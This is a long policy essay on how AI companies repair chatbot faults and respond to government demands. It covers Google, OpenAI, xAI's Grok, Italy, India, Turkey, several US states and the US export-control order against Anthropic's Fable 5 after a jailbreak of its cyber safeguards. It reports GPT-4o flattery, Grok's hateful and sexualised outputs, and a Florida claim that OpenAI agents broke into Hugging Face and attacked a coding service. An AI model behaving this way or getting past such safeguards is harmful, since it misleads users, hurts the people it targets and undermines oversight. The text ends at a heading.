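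Two reworded queries about liver function tests (LFTs), "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced summaries. Google said it was reviewing them, according to The Independent. TechBriefly (2026) reported that TechCrunch had checked several hours after the Guardian's article appeared and found that these variations no longer produced summaries. Google therefore extended the fix within hours once journalists had supplied the new wordings, but journalists could not supply every possible wording. A liver charity welcomed the removals and warned that a question asked in another way might still produce a misleading summary.

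It is unclear how long Google took to make the first removals, because it does not comment on individual cases. The removals changed little else. Android Authority reported that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general. People who used those phrases saw short excerpts from ordinary search results instead. If Google had blocked summaries for all questions about liver tests, it would have caught more rewordings of those phrases but also removed more answers that were accurate.

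### Fixes in the second half of 2026

Newer models still have these problems. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT addressed them by name at the start of nearly every answer. OpenAI instructed the model to use names less often. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in late November, users complained of the opposite. One reported that ChatGPT had not used their name in six conversations, and another said it used generic pet names even though it had their preferred nickname in memory.

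Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reported in early December that a fix was on its way to users, about two weeks after the new complaints began. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel said the company had "overcorrected" when it gave the instruction to the previous model. GPT-6.2 may have followed the same instruction more strictly. A company that keeps a patch after an election or a crisis should therefore retest it whenever it changes the model.

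From 19 August, Grok gave some users strings of unrelated words instead of answers. The company called this a "rare temporary generation glitch", advised users to start a new chat, and noted that its status page showed no incidents. Some users still received nonsense after refreshing the page, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), but TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault. An authority trying to verify a fix would have the same difficulty, and a status page would not help because it shows only whether a service is running, not whether its answers are right.

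The US government's America.gov chatbot changed faster than most of the companies' products. The Straits Times reported that the chatbot stopped answering questions about the 2020 election the day after its launch but still contradicted President Trump's claim about record inflation. The change therefore seems fairly narrow. Nobody has explained it, so it does not show how long a deliberate fix takes.

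### Repair times and side effects

These cases are too few to give a typical repair time. They became public because users or journalists noticed them, and a company that quietly corrects an answer within minutes may leave no public record. The companies also reported most of these times themselves, and they decide when to say they discovered a fault.

Government orders would differ from these cases in two ways. First, the authority would tell the company about the problem, which would save time on detection, but the company would have to check the order and the facts behind it. Second, in several of these cases the company had caused the fault through a recent change and could reverse that change, which is rarely possible when a government objects to an answer the chatbot has always given.

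| Case | Part changed | First change | Full repair | Side effects and remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | System prompt, then model version | Same day that staff recognised the problem | About 2 days, possibly longer for paying users | Rollback removed the update's other changes |
| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | System prompt | Within hours of the faulty change | Exact time unclear | Cause of the Holocaust remarks unclear |
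| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Replies paused, then old instructions removed | At least 3 hours after staff noticed | Reported by 12 July, 4 days later | All replies on X stopped; another prompt patch a week later |
| "David Mayer" in ChatGPT, 2024 | Name filter | About a week after the first public report | Same time, for this name only | Other names still ended chats |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time, early 2026 | Model setting | 25 days after the mistake | Same time | None reported |
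| AI Overviews on liver tests, January 2026 | Summaries for specific queries | Not public | Known rewordings gone within hours of the article | No summary for these queries; other wordings might still produce one |
| ChatGPT's use of names, late 2026 | Instructions to the model | About 2 weeks after the new complaints | Rollout under way in early December | The fault was itself a side effect of an earlier fix |
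| Grok's nonsense answers, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Some users still affected after refreshing |

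## Cases in which governments objected to a chatbot's answers

When a company fixes its own chatbot, it decides what to change and how quickly. A government that objects to an answer may make those decisions for the company, or it may complain publicly and leave the company to guess what would satisfy it. Between 2023 and 2026, officials in Italy, India, Turkey and the United States objected through court orders, regulators' notices, letters and a remark at a hearing. Few of them asked for a change as simple as correcting the closing time in example A.

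### Italy, India and five US states in 2023 and 2024

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used its powers under the General Data Protection Regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, that it did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

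OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy about a day later. The block affected every user in the country, including those who had never asked about a person. It also did less than the Garante wanted, because the model's weights stayed the same and ChatGPT could still make false statements about Italians to users elsewhere.

The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had added clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. People could also ask OpenAI to erase false information about themselves, but the company said that correcting it was not yet technically possible. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after the original order.

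In February 2024, India's government got a quick result without issuing an order. A user had asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the chatbot replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, wrote on X that the answer violated India's IT rules and criminal law. He set no deadline and did not say what Gemini should answer instead.

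Within about a day, Google said it had "worked quickly to address this issue". Gemini then began to decline the question and suggest a web search. This removed both the description the minister disliked and any account of the debate about it. Google could have made a narrower change by having Gemini give the views of Modi's critics and defenders, but the minister might have objected to that too.

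The closest real parallel to example A came from the United States a few months later. After President Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024, Grok falsely told users for more than a week that the deadline for putting a new candidate on the ballot had passed in nine states. On 5 August, the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Elon Musk, asking that xAI send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a website run by an association of state officials.

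The letter had no legal force and requested immediate changes without setting a deadline. About three weeks later, Grok began showing a link to Vote.gov, the federal government's voting site, before answering election questions. The link covered far more than the one false claim and did not suppress any answers. However, it did not correct the model, so users could still see a wrong answer below it.

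### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as unbiased sources of facts, so a misleading answer could be a deceptive business practice under Missouri law. *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, a column in Platformer, describes the letters and criticises them sharply.

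Bailey demanded internal records, including "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a "deliberately curated response", but he did not ask for a particular ranking of presidents. As Platformer points out, the demand could cover nearly everything a company has written about training its models. A company that wanted to end the matter would have had to guess which change would help. It could have trained the chatbot to rank Trump higher or to refuse such questions, but neither change would have made the answer more accurate, because there is no authoritative ranking of presidents.

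Two law professors told Platformer that the companies had a strong case. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not allow him to threaten an investigation to change how a chatbot ranks the president. She cited the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling for the National Rifle Association. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory ridiculous but thought winning in court might not be the aim. Officials can use the documents they obtain to embarrass a company and then demand policy changes.

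None of the four companies publicly defended its chatbot's answer at the time. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply to Platformer. There is no public evidence that any of the four changed its model because of the letters, but a small change to one kind of political answer would be hard for outsiders to detect.

The companies were also under scrutiny for possibly yielding to government pressure. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in AI products. Bailey himself had helped lead Missouri's case against federal pressure on social media platforms, which the Supreme Court dismissed in 2024. A company that gives in to one official's informal request may therefore have to explain that decision to another later.

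### Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

In October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn objected to a more serious error, in which Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained at a Senate hearing that language models sometimes generate false information, Blackburn replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day, according to Mchangama's *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*.

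Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. The company said it had built Gemma for developers and never meant it to answer the public's factual questions. Developers could still use the model through an API, and anyone who had downloaded the weights kept them.

Google did less than Blackburn had demanded, since it did not shut Gemma down. The fix was still very broad for people who used the website, because they lost all access to the model there. A filter for the false accusations would have been narrower, although such filters can go wrong, as OpenAI's block on the name "David Mayer" did.

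Mchangama, who runs a free speech research centre, treats the episode as an example of officials pressing companies to censor chatbots. The timing supports his view, but Google's explanation is also plausible. A false accusation against a real person can be defamatory, so Blackburn had a possible legal claim. A court would have examined the statements one by one, but Google made a decision about the whole model within a day, without anyone having to prove a claim.

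In another example Mchangama gives from the same month, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters before national elections that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral were "unreliable and clearly biased" when they recommended parties. A public warning can take effect the same day and leaves the answers open to inspection, but it does not reach people who miss the news.

### Turkey's orders against Grok

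On 9 July 2025, the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*. Grok had reportedly insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values when people asked it certain questions in Turkish. The authorities had identified about 50 posts. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* reported that they cited laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. The telecommunications regulator then carried out the ban.

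X removed some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey. bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* describes this response but not how long it took. Unlike hiding a post in Turkey, where the court had ruled, removing it also prevented people in other countries from reading it.

The July order covered only existing posts and did not require xAI to change the model, so Grok could have written another insult the next day. According to bianet, the insults followed a temporary loosening of Grok's content filters, which the company later reversed. Grok praised Hitler in the same week as the insults, and xAI had to fix its prompts for that reason anyway, so it is unclear what part the court played in the fix.

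Global Voices also quotes an official statement from Grok's account, in which xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to ban hate speech. The statement does not mention Turkey. When Global Voices asked Grok about the ruling, Grok replied that it was still available to Turkish users "with a bit more caution". That answer isn't evidence of a change, because a chatbot can describe its settings plausibly without having any information about them.

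It is also unclear whether Turkey ordered a ban on Grok. In July, Transport and Infrastructure Minister Abdulkadir Uraloğlu said the country had not imposed a total ban but would if necessary. bianet later wrote that the July investigation had produced an order to ban Grok, which was never carried out.

Another order followed in September 2025, against Grok's whole account on X. The Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), which monitors online censorship in Turkey, reported the order before anyone had disclosed which court issued it. The order relied on Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which allows blocking to protect national security and public order and gives companies four hours to comply. X had not blocked the account in Turkey when bianet published its report.

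The September order covered every post on the account, including harmless ones. But it would have done little to keep Grok's answers from Turkish users, because it did not cover the separate chatbot built into X. Users who could no longer mention Grok in a public post could have asked the same question in a private chat.

### India's 72-hour notice about Grok's images

In early January 2026, people used Grok to create sexualised images of women and children and publish them on X. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent X a notice on 2 January. Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*, describes three demands:

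- X had to stop the creation and spread of offensive, indecent or illegal material immediately.
- It had to audit how Grok processes prompts and generates images, so that its safeguards would block prohibited results.
- It had to suspend or delete the accounts of users who broke the rules.

The ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. It relied on the Information Technology Act and its rules, and warned that X could lose its safe harbour under section 79 of the Act. India's three-hour rule was not yet in force. Because the images were posts that X hosted, the ministry could address X as a platform without settling whether a chatbot's developer is an intermediary.

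The ministry gave X two more days, and the company replied on 7 January. The reply was long, but officials said it mostly described existing policies and lacked details of removals and future safeguards, so they asked for more information. Government sources then said that X had admitted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts, according to The Hitavada's *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance* (2026). This became public about nine days after the notice.

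The figures come from the government, and there is no public list of the 3,500 items, so outsiders can't tell whether X removed only illegal images or lawful ones too. The ministry's terms were broad enough to cover both. News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026) says that the ministry wanted to prevent "obscene, nude, indecent and explicit content". A sexualised image of a child is illegal in any context, but some nude or indecent images are lawful in many countries.

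Blocking posts and accounts also did not change the image generator. On 4 January, X said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This was 12 days after India's notice, and the original deadline for the report had been three days. By then, Britain's regulator had opened an investigation and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so the notice was at most one of several reasons for the change.

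According to The Hitavada, the ministry told X to remove the material without destroying evidence, and the European Commission reportedly asked X to keep its documents about Grok for longer. A company that rushed to delete everything permanently could satisfy one authority and obstruct another. Three US senators instead asked Apple and Google to suspend X and Grok from their app stores. If the stores had agreed, people would have lost access to both apps entirely because of one function.

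### Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit brings claims under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reported that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September.

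On 28 September, Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the requests. OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It could not collect data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, or misrepresent how safe, reliable and accurate the chatbot is. It would also have to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In the motion, Uthmeier also objected to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

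In *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, Walker and Lotz (2026) called the motion a request for an emergency injunction. In mid-November, seven weeks after the motion, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the case as under deliberation and showed no later event. There is no sign that OpenAI has changed ChatGPT because of the motion.

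The request about first-person language would affect more answers than any other demand described here, since a chatbot can write "I" in a reply about almost anything. OpenAI could add a rule to the system prompt within minutes, but ChatGPT would probably break it more often as a conversation grew longer.

The ban on new models would reach well beyond Florida, because OpenAI cannot train a model for only some states. Much of the evidence in the motion is also not about answers, such as the incidents in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and attacked a coding service. Those incidents may support stricter controls on agents, but they have little bearing on whether ChatGPT should use the word "I".

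Uthmeier cited Altman's public calls for limits as support, and the motion says that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Supporting a general rule doesn't mean consenting to this order, though. OpenAI can contest the state's evidence before it has to change anything, which is an advantage of the court procedure over a minister's post or a senator's remark. But the procedure would be too slow to correct a wrong poll closing time on election day.

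### What happened to the America.gov chatbot

The US government runs the America.gov chatbot itself, so it did not need to press a company to change the answers. On launch day, 29 September 2026, the chatbot contradicted President Trump on climate change, term limits and the 2020 election (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). Asked about widespread voter fraud in 2020, it answered that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", according to The Straits Times. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, shared a screenshot of the chatbot's statement that Joe Biden had won.

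The chatbot began refusing questions on the day it launched. Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, reported by mid-afternoon in Washington on 29 September that it had stopped answering the question of who won. On 30 September, it responded to the question about fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users still received answers about the election and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while others received refusals.

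The headline of Weissert's story goes beyond these observations and states that the White House made the chatbot stop answering. The Straits Times wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information, without confirming or denying a deliberate change to the election answers.

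A deliberate change is the most likely explanation. The refusals appeared within hours of embarrassing publicity, and they are worded as if a rule prohibited the topic. The chatbot's answer about inflation did not change, which suggests that it had not become more cautious about everything. A new line in the system prompt or an output filter could have caused this pattern, but the answers don't show which.

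The mixed results have several possible causes. The chatbot's operator may have released a change to some users before others, or a filter may have reacted to some wordings but not others. Language models also vary their answers to identical questions, so a few screenshots can't show how often the chatbot refused. Measuring that would have required asking the same questions many times, before and after the change.

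The refusal also misdescribed what the chatbot withheld. The winner of the 2020 election is a matter of official record, and stating it is not political commentary. An operator that treats a fact as an opinion because a powerful person disputes it could treat the casualty figure in example B the same way.

### Speed and legal basis in the ten cases

The table lists what each authority used to support its demand, how long the company had to respond, and what changed first. The last column compares that change with what the authority demanded.

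| Case | Legal basis | Deadline | First known change | Compared with the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Order under data protection law | Immediate; 20 days to report | Withdrawal in Italy after about 1 day | Broader for users, but weights unchanged |
| India, Gemini, 2024 | Minister cited laws but issued no order | None | Refusals after about 1 day | Broader than the disputed statement |
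| Five US states, Grok, 2024 | None | "Immediately", no date | Link to Vote.gov after about 3 weeks | Similar, but with a different website |
| Missouri, four chatbots, 2025 | Threat of a consumer-law claim | None for changing answers | None known | No specific change requested |
| Turkey, Grok's posts, July 2025 | Court order | Probably 4 hours | Posts removed or hidden; time unclear | Same posts, but some removed outside Turkey too |
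| Turkey, Grok's account, September 2025 | Court order | 4 hours | None when reported | Not enforced when reported |
| US senator, Gemma, 2025 | None | None | Withdrawal from AI Studio after 1 day | Narrower, since other access remained |
| India, Grok's images, 2026 | Notice under the IT Act | 72 hours to report, plus 2 days | About 3,500 items blocked within 9 days | Unclear without a list of the items |
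| Florida, ChatGPT, 2026 | Motion in a state court | None unless the court grants it | None known | No ruling by mid-November |
| America.gov, 2026 | None needed | None known | Some refusals within hours | No public demand |

The fastest changes were all refusals or withdrawals. ChatGPT in Italy, Gemini, Gemma and the America.gov chatbot each changed within about a day, and none gave a better answer as a result. Grok's link to an official voting site, the clearest case of added information, took about three weeks to appear, although an operator can add a link in minutes. Ten publicised cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the technical evidence that blocking a subject is easier than getting every answer about it right.

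A quick response would have been most useful for Grok's false ballot deadlines. The officials knew the correct dates, the error could have misled voters, and a correction would have deprived no one of anything. The harm was limited because Grok made the mistake more than three months before the election. Gemma's false accusations were also urgent for the people they named, but they justified fixing those statements more clearly than removing the whole model from a website.

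The case for speed was just as strong for the sexualised images. With every hour, people could make more of them and copy those already on X, and the worst images required no debate about accuracy or context. India's notice sensibly demanded an immediate stop and a later report. But it applied the same demand to clearly illegal images and merely indecent ones, and only the clearly illegal ones justified so little time for review.

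Turkey's July order came from a court, cited a statute and listed specific posts, which is more than most of the other demands did, but that did not justify haste. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* that a conviction for insulting the president had violated freedom of expression, and that the Turkish law behind it gave the head of state excessive protection. A few more days of access to rude posts about Erdoğan would have done little harm compared with a day of wrong voting information. A developer that checks only whether an order is formally valid would treat orders to correct either one as equally urgent.

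Officials most clearly relied on pressure instead of law when they objected to political answers. Chandrasekhar cited laws, but Google changed Gemini's answer before any court or regulator had found that it broke them. Bailey threatened to use a consumer law to challenge a ranking that the First Amendment probably protects. Waiting for a court would not have put anyone in obvious danger in either case. Google avoided a dispute with the Indian government by quickly having Gemini decline the question, but this also meant that no judge had to decide whether a chatbot may tell people what Modi's critics think of him.

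## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day it demanded their removal. Officials were worried that one of the models could help hackers, not about an answer they disliked. But the company had only hours to respond, and the withdrawal affected many more people than the order named. Both could also happen in a dispute over information.

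Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to everyone but added classifiers that pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

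### The demand on 12 June

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call on 11 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the next day's times, and Anthropic gives the exact time of the letter. All times are US Eastern.

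- **Early Friday:** Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, according to an administration official.
- **1 p.m.:** The government phoned and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that placed both models under export controls.
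- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lost access to Fable 5.

The 90 minutes would have ended at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. The reported times therefore don't support some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), that treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter. The phone call was informal pressure, at least as the company's source describes it, while the letter was an order that took effect immediately. Anthropic needed about four and a half hours to carry it out.

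The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. The source at Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier warning that the government saw Fable 5 as a threat, which conflicts with the official's account of hours of talks. Accounts also differ on whether the government approved the release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved it, but another source close to the company said only that officials had not objected. Most of these claims come from anonymous sources, so only the letter and its consequences are well documented.

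### Why every customer lost access

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not order the company to switch them off for Americans. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access inside the United States can count as an export. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a French engineer in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

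Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people can open an account without stating their nationality. An IP address gives only an approximate location, which users can disguise, and can't distinguish an American from a foreign colleague in the same office. Other companies had also built the models into their own software through the API, so Anthropic often did not deal directly with the users. Anthropic could comply immediately only by withdrawing both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

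The government may have wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If that is accurate, a nationality check might not have satisfied the government.

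### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, but it did not describe the jailbreak or explain how the jailbreak created that risk.

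Officials gave other reasons anonymously. One told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not have met that condition by changing Fable 5. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

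Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) also reported him saying that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

The concern behind the order was reasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's cyber safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. Whether Amazon had found such a jailbreak is a technical question, and officials have not published their evidence.

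### Anthropic's objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic later published test results to support this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do this too.

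These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had a strong interest in the result. But some outsiders agreed with it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, which contradicts Anthropic's tests.

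Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A worldwide ban on access by foreigners was unprecedented.

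The legal basis is doubtful too. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the government withdrew the controls 18 days later.

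On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. They asked whether the company had seen the evidence, whether it had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it had to do to restore access (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Perez's survey had found AI laws similarly vague about restoring a stopped service.

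In *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, Uren (2026) criticises both sides. He argues that phone calls from Amazon's chief executive are a poor system for managing national security risks. He also thinks Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns and should simply have agreed to reassess its safeguards.

### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they worked with several agencies. The US official who spoke to Axios said that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rejected the company's first changes as insufficient. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

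The main fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not measure how well it would stop a new technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of rejected fixes.

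The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5's was already larger than any earlier model's. The company did not publish how many more false alarms the June change caused. Programmers still received answers to flagged requests, but from a weaker model.

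Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

On 1 September, two months after Fable 5's return, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them, so the 60% does not show how much more accurate the classifier became. The new policy also allowed much of what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

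### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether the jailbreak was serious. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company began drafting a scale that scores each jailbreak on four points:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
2. **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works for.
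3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain it.

In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, the scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

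The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it helped a model find the flaw when no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak that led to the order would also score at or near zero. This makes the scale convenient for the company, and the government has not publicly committed to using it. However, using it would at least have required both sides to say what they disagreed about. Officials could have named a capability that other models lacked, and Anthropic could have tested the claim.

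Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It promised to report significant jailbreaks, share its fixes for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises.

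### Lessons for demands about information

The government in example B could also begin with a phone call and explain itself later. The developer, like Anthropic, would then have to decide how seriously to take a claim without seeing the evidence. But it could more easily limit the effect to certain users, because a government usually wants to control what people in its own country see, and a company can estimate a user's location much more reliably than their nationality.

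The evidence in example B would be harder to assess. Anthropic and CAISI could try the reported technique on the model and count how often the new classifier stopped it, but no such test can settle a disputed death toll. Officials also had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but the government in example B would be asking the developer to trust its number while withholding the evidence.

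Anthropic's comparison with other models also applies poorly to example A. Removing help from one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if several chatbots give voters the wrong closing time, each needs a correction, and the error is more urgent because more voters will see it.

A short suspension is easier to justify for a dangerous capability. If the jailbreak had given hackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, they could have done serious and irreversible damage within a few hours. Uren's advice to say yes also makes sense for an extra safeguard, which mostly inconveniences programmers and can be loosened later. But if the developer in example B said yes, people could lose accurate information about a war while it was still going on.

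The June order may also make informal pressure more effective. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. He was talking about security, but a developer that needs the government's approval for its next release may find it harder to refuse an official who calls about a casualty figure.

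## Studies of wrongful removal under takedown laws

A developer that fears the consequences of refusing an official may comply even when the demand is unfounded. Web hosts, search engines and social networks have faced a similar choice for more than twenty years, and researchers have studied how often they remove lawful material. Most of this research concerns private complaints about stored pages and posts, so its error rates don't apply directly to government orders about chatbots, although some of the causes of error do.

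Daphne Keller, who worked on removal requests at Google for years, describes 14 studies and data sources in a 2021 overview for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. She explains that it is usually cheapest and safest for a company to grant a request without questioning it.

The evidence is lopsided, though. Most of the studies concern copyright, because companies have published far more data about it. Many of the researchers also had a particular interest in protecting lawful speech. Keller would like more data from people harmed by illegal content, which could show how often companies leave up material they should remove.

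### Fake complaints in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands

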